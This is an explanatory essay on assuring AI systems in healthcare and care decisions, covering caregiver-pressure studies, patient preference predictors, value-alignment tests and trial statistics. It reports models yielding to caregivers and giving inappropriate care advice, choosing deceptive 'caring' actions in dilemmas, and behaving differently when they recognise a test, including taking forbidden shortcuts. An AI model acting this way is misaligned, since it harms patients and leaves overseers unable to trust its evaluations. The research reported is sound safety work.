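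The researchers kept the patient's condition fixed and varied the caregiver across 13 versions of each conversation. The caregiver stated no preference in one version, pressed for the worse option in another, and pressed for the right one in a third. The other ten versions used five personas, such as a caregiver who was frightened or who claimed to know the patient best, each with and without a request for the worse option. A separate model judged each reply and stopped at the first one that would have given the patient inappropriate care.

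Six models responded to all the cases. The last two columns of the table count only cases where a model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate.

| Model | Appropriate first answer to a neutral question | Inappropriate advice by turn five, no stated preference | Inappropriate advice by turn five, caregiver wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
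| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

When a caregiver kept pressing for the right option, failure rates stayed close to those in the neutral conversations, so persistence alone did not cause the failures. The personas by themselves added only 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points. But some combinations produced more failures than a request alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate reached 65.2% when the caregiver asked for the worse option and stressed that the proper care was hard to manage. Families often have such difficulties, and a good adviser would take them seriously while still protecting the patient's interests.

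Most failures came after the first reply. When a caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 7.1% of cases at the first reply and in 42.0% after one more message. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's ordinary spit-up while repeating its clinical objections. Depending on the model, the judge rated 78.0% to 91.4% of the failures under this pressure as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

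In 112 of the eldercare cases, the older person could plausibly have asked for advice directly, so the researchers ran each case twice, once with the patient typing and once with the patient's adult child. Pressing for the worse option raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when the patient did it and by 33.4 points when the child did, with no clear difference between the two. This is a concern because the two requests should be treated differently. A man who understands the risks may turn down a treatment for himself, but his son's dislike of it is not a good reason to withhold it from him. A model talking to the son should at least ask what his father wants. Under pressure from a caregiver, the models asked about the patient's wishes, or suggested checking them, in only 12.6% of the replies where a conversation first went wrong and 17.5% of the final replies in conversations that stayed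 appropriate.

The true effect may be much smaller than the table suggests. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about older people and children. Both found the same pattern as the automatic judge, but on a matched subset, their ratings showed that pressure for the worse option raised failures by 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 in the judge's ratings. The caregivers were also simulated and instructed to keep asking, so the figures don't show how often real families would get bad advice. Adding an instruction to put the patient's care first while acknowledging the caregiver's preferences reduced failures but didn't eliminate them. In the children's cases, where the caregiver had both a persona and a preference for worse care, it cut failures from 56.7% to 42.1% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 40.1% to 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

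### Deciding for someone who has lost capacity

Some patients cannot say what care they want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state, and doctors asked her family whether to keep feeding her through a tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

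In many countries, family members who decide for a patient should follow substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this principle into a factual question, what the patient would choose in these circumstances if she still had the capacity to decide, and a moral claim, that the surrogate ought to choose the same. The main alternative is to do whatever best promotes the patient's well-being. A small child has never had settled views about treatment, so substituted judgement gives parents very little guidance.

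Surrogates misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to earlier research cited in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). When it is unclear which treatment is medically best, Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance. Few patients have left written wishes to consult instead. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) reports that 30% of American adults take part in advance care planning.

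In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical remedy, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would use large surveys asking people about themselves and the treatment they would want in imagined illnesses. A model would then estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first version to use machine learning, trained on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as the two thirds usually quoted for relatives. But the figure for relatives comes from other studies, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model would beat the relatives of these particular people.

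Earp and colleagues want to build a more personal tool by further training a large language model on the patient's own emails, health records, past treatment choices and answers to questionnaires. This "digital psychological twin" would predict which treatment the patient would want, how certain she would be, and how she would want others to reach the decision. It might predict that S would want to continue even if most women of her age would not. They were still working on a full prototype in April 2026, when they answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

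### Autonomy and authenticity

The oldest objection is that a correct guess about what a patient wants can still fail to respect the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique from May 2026, argues that factors reflecting the patient's own values should guide treatment, rather than correlations with race, age or social class. Using personal data addresses much of this objection, if the model really relies on it. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox pointed out that a retrained model could fall back on the most common view in its original training data, so its answer would be a population average that looked personal. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly the new data counts, and that only experiments will settle the matter.

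Starke and Jox also doubted that a language model could understand a patient's reasons. The reply is that families don't always understand them either, and that it helps to know a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. A model could also cite evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke. His family could check that the email exists and judge how much weight it deserves, but they couldn't be sure the prediction was based on it.

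People present an edited version of themselves online, so a predictor trained on their social media may not reflect their real values. Earp and colleagues accept this, but note that patients also edit their values when they fill in official forms in front of relatives, and that anyone could exclude social media from their own predictor. Some people may not want a machine to infer their wishes at all. Refusing in advance works for people who plan ahead, but most don't, and predictors are meant for those who don't. For these patients, the 2024 proposal lists several options, from asking the family's permission to going ahead without consent, without recommending one.

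With dementia, a person's present wishes may also conflict with her earlier ones, and better data can't remove that difficulty. Suppose the woman who wants to walk to the shop wrote in emails ten years ago that she would hate to worry her daughter. A predictor trained on those emails might indicate that she would want the door locked, even though she now wants to go out. Earp and colleagues say that carers should ask about a patient's present wishes, both as clues to earlier ones and because they may matter in themselves. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which wishes should take priority.

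### Training an AI agent while the patient can still answer

In a study published in December 2025, Sim and colleagues ran workshops in Singapore where 15 people aged 41 to 68 trained an agent built on GPT-4o to represent their wishes about care. Participants recorded what they valued in daily life and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and chose in each whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only afterwards.

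Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched what people decided on their own in 56 cases (75%), so the higher figure partly measures its power to persuade. In those nine cases, participants may have thought harder and changed their minds for good reasons, or they may have given way to a fluent explanation. A patient in a coma cannot reconsider a choice or be swayed by an explanation. One participant noticed the reverse problem, that the agent "never said no", like the models that gave in to caregivers.

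The participants imagined various roles for such an agent, including a teaching aid, a defender of their wishes in a family dispute, and a proxy whose decisions a human would sign off on. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so without an AI proxy, some people may have a stranger making their decisions.

McElfresh and colleagues showed in 2020 that the same prediction model could serve very different purposes. Their imaginary CareDecider acts as a patient's proxy. In one case, it predicts with 94% confidence that a woman in a coma would want life support, partly because she is strongly religious and 97% of strongly religious users said they would. PrefList uses the model only to choose questions for the patient, such as what a man whose cancer might return would want if he had a month to live. His doctors see his answers but not the prediction. PrefList seems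 safer to start with because the patient can correct it, but a model trained mostly on older white men might still lead to the wrong questions for other people, and nobody would notice which questions were missing.

### Choosing between patients

Even perfect knowledge of patients' wishes would not settle which of two patients should get a donor kidney, because both want it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models from 2024 and 2025 choices that earlier researchers had put to members of the public. Each choice was between two patients who differed in features such as age, drinking habits and number of dependent relatives.

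When one patient was better placed in every respect, over 90% of people usually agreed on whom to choose, and the models chose the same way. The models differed from people when each patient had some advantages over the other. People generally gave more weight to youth than to light drinking, but might still prefer an older patient to a young heavy drinker who had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people chose.

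The models' responses also varied far less than people's. Across 14 scenarios, 17.3% of human responses went against the majority choice, while the figure for individual models ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. When the researchers offered a coin flip as an alternative to choosing, people took it fairly often across the scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

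Further training on 3,960 choices by 132 people brought the models closer to people's choices. The best, Qwen 3 14B, went from predicting 58% of choices to 77%, though a simple decision tree did slightly better. The retrained models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. The simplified dilemmas left out the medical matching that governs real transplants, and newer models may behave differently.

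Always following the majority view has a larger effect when one system makes every decision. Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to one kind of patient and 40% to another. If a hundred independent committees each allocated one kidney and split the same way, about 40 kidneys would go to the second kind of patient. A single system that always followed the majority would give those patients none. The committees are not obviously fairer, since a patient's chances would depend on which committee he got, and many people would prefer a single published rule. But someone has to choose that rule, and the patients who lose under it will want to know who chose it and why.

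### Legitimacy as part of the guarantee

Testers measure accuracy by comparing a system's decisions with the right answers. Doctors largely agree on the safe dose of a drug, but there is no right answer in the same sense about who should get a kidney, so the score depends on whose answers the tester used. A model that predicts 77% of the choices of 132 survey participants has learned something about those participants, but nobody gave them authority over who gets a transplant. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a system which turns disagreement into one confident answer makes that answer harder to contest.

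The same issue arises within families when a patient can no longer decide. Some ethicists argue that a more accurate and less biased predictor of the patient's wishes should take over from relatives. On accuracy alone, a predictor that was right 71% of the time should replace a daughter who was right 67% of the time. Many people would object that her mother may have chosen her for the role, and that she has to live with the decision and answer for it. But some patients care more about getting the treatment they want. In one survey that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family once they learned that surrogates often don't know patients' preferences. The fairest course is to ask people how they want these decisions made while they can still answer, and to let them choose a relative even if a predictor would be more accurate.

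Legitimacy can't replace accuracy. Even if a public body had openly voted to rank patients by predicted cost, the software would still have passed over sicker people. A majority can also agree on something cruel, and consultation takes time that patients may not have. But where people reasonably disagree about what matters, a guarantee has to cover more than the error rate. The maker of the door lock should also have to state whose wishes the hours follow and who approved them, and someone outside the family should be able to object on the mother's behalf.

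## Testing whether a system shares human values

Even if the woman with dementia, her daughter and her doctor agree on what the door lock should aim for, somebody still has to check that the lock they bought pursues that aim. Watching it for a month would help, but the month might not include an icy morning or an evening when the carer is late. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) proposed a quicker "driver's test" for values, a short set of questions that a person could put to any system and that only a system with suitable values would pass. They took their definition of alignment from the Asilomar principle and tried to turn its requirement for assurance into a problem with a provable answer.

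### Alignment within a margin

A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in every situation it can meet, or how likely it is to take each action. A reward function gives each situation a number for how good it is, and in this test the numbers come from a human. The value of a policy from some situation is the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Let B(s) be the value of the best possible policy from situation s, and V(s) the value of the system's policy, both by the human's reward function. The system is aligned within ε if

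B(s) − V(s) ≤ ε, for every situation s

If ε is zero, alignment is exact, and the system does as well as possible by human standards. The condition covers every situation, so it is much stricter than a limit on average errors. A lock that works perfectly all year but traps the woman inside during a fire fails for any sensible ε. The definition does not depend on how a system reaches its choices, so a system whose rewards differ from the human's is still aligned if those rewards lead it to equally good actions.

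A test can wrongly approve a system that falls outside ε (a false pass) or wrongly reject one that falls within it (a false fail). The tester sets a maximum rate for each error, then looks for the shortest test that respects both limits. In care, a false fail may deprive a family of a useful product, but a false pass puts a bad one in their home, so it makes sense to set a much lower limit on false passes.

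### Two questions about a walk

The woman could go to the shop alone, go with someone, or stay in. Suppose the family scores each option for independence and safety and gives the two equal weight.

| Option | Independence | Safety | Family's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Going accompanied | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Staying in | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The accompanied walk is best. Suppose the system scores the options on the same two features, but with unknown weights x for independence and y for safety. The accompanied walk then scores 2x + 2y, going alone scores 3x and staying in scores 3y.

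The tester asks whether the system prefers the accompanied walk to going alone. A yes means that 2x + 2y > 3x, so x is less than twice y. The tester then asks whether it prefers the accompanied walk to staying in. A yes means that 2x + 2y > 3y, so y is less than twice x. Two yeses show that the ratio of x to y is between one half and two. The tester doesn't need to know the exact weights, because the system would choose the accompanied walk at every ratio in that range.

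A system that weighted independence three times as heavily as safety would score going alone at 9 and the accompanied walk at 8, so it would fail the first question. By the family's scores, its choice would be one point worse than the best option. If the family had set ε at 1, that system would count as aligned, and so would every other, since no option is more than one point below the best. The questions also have to ask for a strict preference, because a system with both weights at zero would truthfully agree that the accompanied walk is at least as good as the alternatives, and might then choose any option.

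A system whose values differ from the family's can still pass if the tester has left out a feature. Suppose the system also gives a weight of 1 to staff convenience, which the family gives no weight. In the test questions the daughter is the companion, so all three options are equally convenient for staff, and the system passes. Later the woman moves to a care home, where an accompanied walk takes a nurse away for an hour, and the system counts that against the walk.

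| Option | Family's total | Staff convenience | System's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going alone | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Going accompanied | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Staying in | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The system now keeps her indoors every day. Testers would have caught the problem if they had asked the system to choose between an inconvenient walk and a convenient day indoors. A system that gives independence and safety a weight of 1 each chooses the walk only if its weight on convenience is below one third. But testers will ask that question only if they already suspect that convenience might affect the system's choices.

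### What the proof requires

Brown and colleagues proved that this method works for far more than three options. In every situation, each pair of a best action and a worse one gives an inequality that the system's weights must satisfy. A computer can list these inequalities and delete any that follow from the others. The rest form a single test for any system. The tester can check the inequalities by reading the system's weights, asking what reward it assigns to situations or how much value it expects from them, or asking which of two sequences of events it prefers.

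The theorem assumes that the system is rational, meaning it always takes the action that best serves one fixed reward function. This assumption lets the tester use a few answers to determine how the system will act in situations nobody asked about. The theorem also assumes that the human's and the system's rewards are both weighted sums of the same known features, which staff convenience violated. The tester also needs truthful answers. If one part of a product answers questions while another part controls the lock, the tester may learn nothing about the lock from the answers.

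The researchers regard the shared features as their biggest assumption. They argue that features can be as complex as anything a neural network learns, and that robots can now detect when their own features fail to explain what a human wants and ask about the missing ones. This helps when the human cares about a feature the robot lacks, but not when the robot gives weight to something the human has overlooked, as in the care home.

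Without such assumptions, no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment. Suppose a lock makes the right decision 99% of the time in some situation and picks a bad one at random otherwise. It has about a 37% chance of passing 100 checks in that situation, and about a 5% chance of passing 300. More checks reduce the chance of a false pass but never eliminate it. A tester who could read the system's exact probability for every action in every situation could verify exact alignment, but only if there were few enough situations to list.

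A sufficiently powerful tester needs only two test environments. Suppose the human's rewards range from 0 for the worst situation to 1 for the best, and the accompanied walk scores 0.7. In each environment, the system can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to either the best situation or the worst. In one environment, the gamble from the walk has a 65% chance of leading to the best situation, so a system that agrees with the human will stay. In the other, the chance is 75%, so it will gamble. A system that does both must value the walk at between 0.65 and 0.75. If it passes for every situation, it is aligned within ε in all environments that share those situations and rewards, even if actions have different effects there. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, this margin of 0.05 either side guarantees an ε of 1, where the highest possible total reward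 is 10.

The figure of two environments is slightly misleading, because the tester needs to know what the system would choose in every situation in both. The tester must also be able to build environments with whatever odds the test requires, which is possible in a simulation but not in a care home.

### Results in grids and simulated traffic

In one experiment, a system had to cross an island laid out as a grid. It gained 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost 1 point for each ordinary square it crossed and 50 for each square of water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational system's alignment. The questions were whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more ordinary squares, and whether it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. On randomly generated grids, tests based on weights or preferences made no mistakes, while tests based only on actions sometimes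 passed misaligned systems.

The researchers then moved to simulated driving, where the tester could not write down the human's reward function and had to infer it from the human's choices between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every system correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the simulated human had answered. Collecting more than 50 answers improved accuracy very little.

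In a pilot with real human preferences, the test's best accuracy fell to 72%, on a set of systems chosen so that guessing would be right about half the time. The pilot was very informal. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves and counted a system as aligned if its driving looked reasonable, a procedure they called unjustified. Raising ε removed questions about small differences in value. At first this stopped the test from failing good systems, but beyond a certain point it mostly let bad ones through. An accuracy of 72% is far too low for a test meant to keep out unsafe systems, and care involves more competing aims than driving.

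### Dilemmas for language models

Many newer care products use large language models, and the theorem applies poorly to them. Nobody can read a model's reward function, if it has anything like one, and its choices can change even when the facts stay the same. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, many models gave worse advice about the same patient after a caregiver had asked for it a few times. Researchers therefore infer a model's values from its responses to many dilemmas instead of trying to prove them.

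For *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), Chiu, Wang and colleagues built AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 situations in which an AI system must choose between two actions. Another language model wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values that supported it, from a list of 16 that includes truthfulness, privacy and care. Human annotators checked a 5% sample and mostly agreed with the labels. When a system chooses an action, the values supporting it each count as winning against the values supporting the other action. The researchers ranked the values by these wins and losses, much as chess federations rate players.

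Researchers tested more than 20 models. The leading models all ranked privacy first or second, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth and eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher told to grade only technique finds a hidden plea for help in a student's essay about a worsening home life. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to tell a human supervisor, and the other two did not. Any school buying such a tool would want to know whether it would report the plea.

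Ranking care highly does not show that a system is safe. Choices labelled as linked to care were 1.69 times as likely as other choices to involve deception and 1.98 times as likely to violate privacy. Across 28 models, those that ranked care higher also tended to do worse on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests (a correlation of −0.48). Part of the link with deception may come from how the dilemmas were written, since in a story about lying to save sick children, the caring choice is also the deceptive one. But human carers can also be tempted to deceive, for example when a relative hides a diagnosis out of kindness.

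### Stated values and actual choices

A model's answers about what it values can be badly misleading, although asking is much easier than studying its choices. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values mattered more, for every pair on a list of 16. Both models ranked privacy 14th, although it came first in their choices. The correlation between the stated and choice-based rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

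Some of this gap comes from forcing the model to answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 24 models and let them answer "depends" or "equal" when asked about values in the abstract. Leaving out those neutral answers brought the stated rankings much closer to the choices. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so almost every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. "It depends" is often the best advice about care, but a system that controls a lock has to leave the door either locked or open, so forced choices are the more relevant evidence for delegation.

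Stated values are poor predictors of choices, in people as well as in AI models. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard values questionnaire and then everyday dilemmas based on Reddit posts. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Few employers would hire a nurse based only on a questionnaire about compassion, and they should give no more weight to a chatbot's description of itself as patient-centred.

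Even a choice in a dilemma is only a written answer about an imaginary situation. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that telling agents a user's values steered the decisions they made for that user on websites, but that the agents remained very sensitive to whatever was prominent on the page. An agent that orders an older person's groceries could be told that she is trying to save money and still buy a more expensive brand because it has the largest picture.

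### Checking a model against its written rules

Some developers publish rules for their models, which gives testers a more definite standard. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and generated 20 test questions for each. The researchers put the questions to 16 models and had other models judge whether each answer complied. Their main measure is a minimal test of whether a developer's model follows the developer's own rules, as judged by the developer's own model. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Because the researchers selected questions that would produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, the scores don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

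Some of the failures were faults in the rules or the judging. One OpenAI rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to generic advice and disclaim expertise. When a situation called for CPR, several models explained how to perform it, and the judges marked them down for giving instructions. A parent whose child has stopped breathing needs those instructions, so a chatbot that scored perfectly on this rule would be worse than one that broke it. Flaws in a specification weaken any guarantee that a system follows it, so somebody who knows about care has to read the specification first.

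### Tests on medical dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues describe the closest medical counterpart to the example of the walk. They wrote 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. For each option, they recorded whether it promoted, violated or did not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. They calculated which weights on the principles best explained the choices of 12 models and 25 American physicians.

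As a group, the physicians gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight. Eight of the models were at least as close to the group's overall weights as most individual physicians were. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. If that pattern carried over to dementia care, these models might be too quick to recommend locking the door.

The models' answers also varied far less than the physicians'. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of physicians. Yet 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases, and they were no less consistent where physicians were divided. Their explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides, so a patient who read one might think the decision had been closer than it was.

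The exact weights are sensitive to how the options are labelled. When other physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, the most important principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The ranking of models by closeness to the physicians changed much less. Claims that one model is further from these physicians than another are therefore safer than claims that a particular model puts fairness first. The panel consisted of volunteers, mostly recruited through academic hospitals, and included no patients or relatives, who may well have a better claim to set the standard.

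*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 cases, most of which involved deciding for a child or for an adult who could not decide. Every model favoured fairness over the other principles, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was at stake. The models mostly interpreted fairness as sharing resources equally, and less often as prioritising the sickest. This could disadvantage a child whose only treatment option is a $2 million gene therapy.

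The models' choices also seemed to depend on who was making the decision. OpenAI's GPT models had 5.7 times the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy when the decision-maker in the case was an individual rather than a committee. The researchers call this an authority bias and worry that models will reinforce existing power structures. Some of this sensitivity is desirable, because an adult patient's own refusal should count for more than a committee's preference. The study also compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case, and nearly all the dilemmas about fairness involved committees, so the effect may come partly from other differences between the cases.

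These tests give conflicting results on how similar models are to one another. Huang and colleagues found almost identical choices across ten models, and Zhao and colleagues found a shared preference for fairness, but Chandak and colleagues found no sign that models varied less than physicians did. A developer could probably find one published test on which its product looks typical and another on which it looks unusual. Before seeing any scores, a hospital should therefore choose dilemmas that resemble its own decisions.

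### When a model recognises the test

Language models may behave differently in a test than in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it studied distinguished internally between the two. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

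*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Models did much better when given a correct description of what the test was for, and much worse when given a wrong one.

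In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer forbidden shortcuts on one task when the instructions said that the task measured behaviour. The previous version's behaviour hardly changed. The author calls the result very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company reports how often its latest model's awareness of a test seems to affect a choice, but not whether this makes the model look better or worse. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

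Medical dilemmas are probably easy to recognise as tests, because a paragraph with two defensible options and an instruction to choose one differs from a message a frightened parent would send. The prescription-renewal system is easier to test fairly because it receives only patients' charts, which a tester can copy from real cases. To test a chatbot, the tester would have to imitate worried parents' messages, including their spelling mistakes, and then compare the results with a sample of real conversations, which requires the families' permission. If a company offers a values test as part of a guarantee, it should state which version of the system it tested, which cases it used, and whether anyone has compared the results with the system's behaviour in real use.

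## Showing that harmful errors are rare

A prescription renewal system can have the right priorities and still misread a kidney test. Counting the patients it harms is the direct way to measure how often it causes harm, but counting works poorly when harm is rare. Suppose a company reports that its software has renewed 250 prescriptions without harming anyone. A system that harmed one patient in a hundred would still have about an 8% chance of producing that record.

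### What a clean record proves

If a system harms patients at a rate p, and each case is independent of the others, the chance that n cases pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen cases this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

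| Cases without harm | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The company's 250 renewals are therefore almost no evidence that it meets a limit like 1 in 10,000, the cost-based margin in the earlier renewal example. Showing that would take about 30,000 cases with no harm, or about 47,000 if one patient is harmed.

Systems that meet the limit can also fail this test. One that harms 1 patient in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without harming anyone. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is still only 74%. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs a system at least ten times safer than the limit.

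Showing that software is nearly as safe as clinicians takes far more data, because the clinicians' error rate is uncertain too. If both make harmful errors in 20 out of 10,000 renewals, a conventional trial would need about three million renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the software makes less than one extra harmful error per 10,000. A large health system could collect that many after launch, but its patients would be relying on the software before it had been shown to be that safe.

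### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that each case is independent of the others. If the 30,000 renewals came from 3,000 patients who each renewed the same tablets ten times, the system may have faced only about 3,000 different problems, and the bound is then closer to 1 in 1,000. A record with no harmful errors also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Strictly, the count restarts with every update, though a developer who changed only the colour of a button could reasonably keep it.

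The formula is also valid only if future patients resemble the ones in the test. The best-known failure of this kind involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, supplied a model that warned staff which patients were likely to develop it. Epic had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale that measures how often a model scores a patient with the condition above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model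 when this outside team published its figures.

Finally, a harm that nobody notices counts as a clean case. If follow-up catches only one harm in five, 250 clean renewals rule out harm rates above about 6% rather than 1.2%. Some harms are also much easier to see than others, so a system that never let the woman with dementia out could have an excellent safety record. A fall on the way to the shop would be in somebody's records, but if she lost strength and became miserable because the door was always locked, that probably wouldn't be.

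### Non-inferiority and the Swedish screening trial

Clinicians also make mistakes, so many trials compare a system with clinicians instead of requiring it to make no errors. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the system is worse than its comparator by no more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. They calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, and the system passes only if the whole range is inside the margin. This is stricter than finding "no significant difference", which a small enough trial will usually find even when one option is much worse.

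The strongest evidence about patients comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each X-ray. In AI-supported screening, software decided whether an X-ray needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists spot cancers.

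The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a screening that did not detect them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, and the trial's margin allowed a ratio of up to 1.20, so the AI passed narrowly. Even a trial of this size can't rule out an 18% increase in interval cancers, or about 3 extra cases per 10,000 women.

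Screening with the AI also caught a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8% without it, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, adds that the AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. Detecting more cancers is not a clear benefit by itself, because screening also finds some that would never have made a woman ill. Interval cancers are therefore the better measure, although they are still a substitute for deaths, which would take a longer and larger trial to compare. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, reports that detection had not declined in an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women.

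This is good evidence for the way Sweden used the software, but a radiologist still looked at every X-ray, and the software decided only whether a second radiologist would too. Another trial in the mammography review, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing an AI reader without a radiologist. The AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as the standard method (interval 0.93 to 1.04), which also counted as non-inferior. But radiologists read the same X-rays, so no woman's result depended on the AI alone.

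Somebody has to choose the margin, and the harm it allows can compound over time. If each new version of a system can be up to 20% worse than the last, four updates could double the harm. Every version should therefore be compared with the original standard of care.

### Agreement with doctors and outcomes for patients

Following patients is slow, so developers often report a system's rate of agreement with doctors, as in Utah's renewal pilot, or doctors' ratings of its work. Suppose that doctors are wrong in 10% of cases and a system agrees with them in 95%. The system is wrong in 5% of cases if it was right in every disagreement, and in 15% if it was wrong in every disagreement. The agreement rate is 95% either way, and any mistake that the system shares with the doctors counts as a success.

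*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that outcomes such as deaths matter more than some other measures but are harder to trace to the model, because they depend on many things besides the model.

Two studies from the same chain of clinics in Kenya reached different results. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool, and independent physicians looked for errors in the records. Devex reports that visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it had improved their care.

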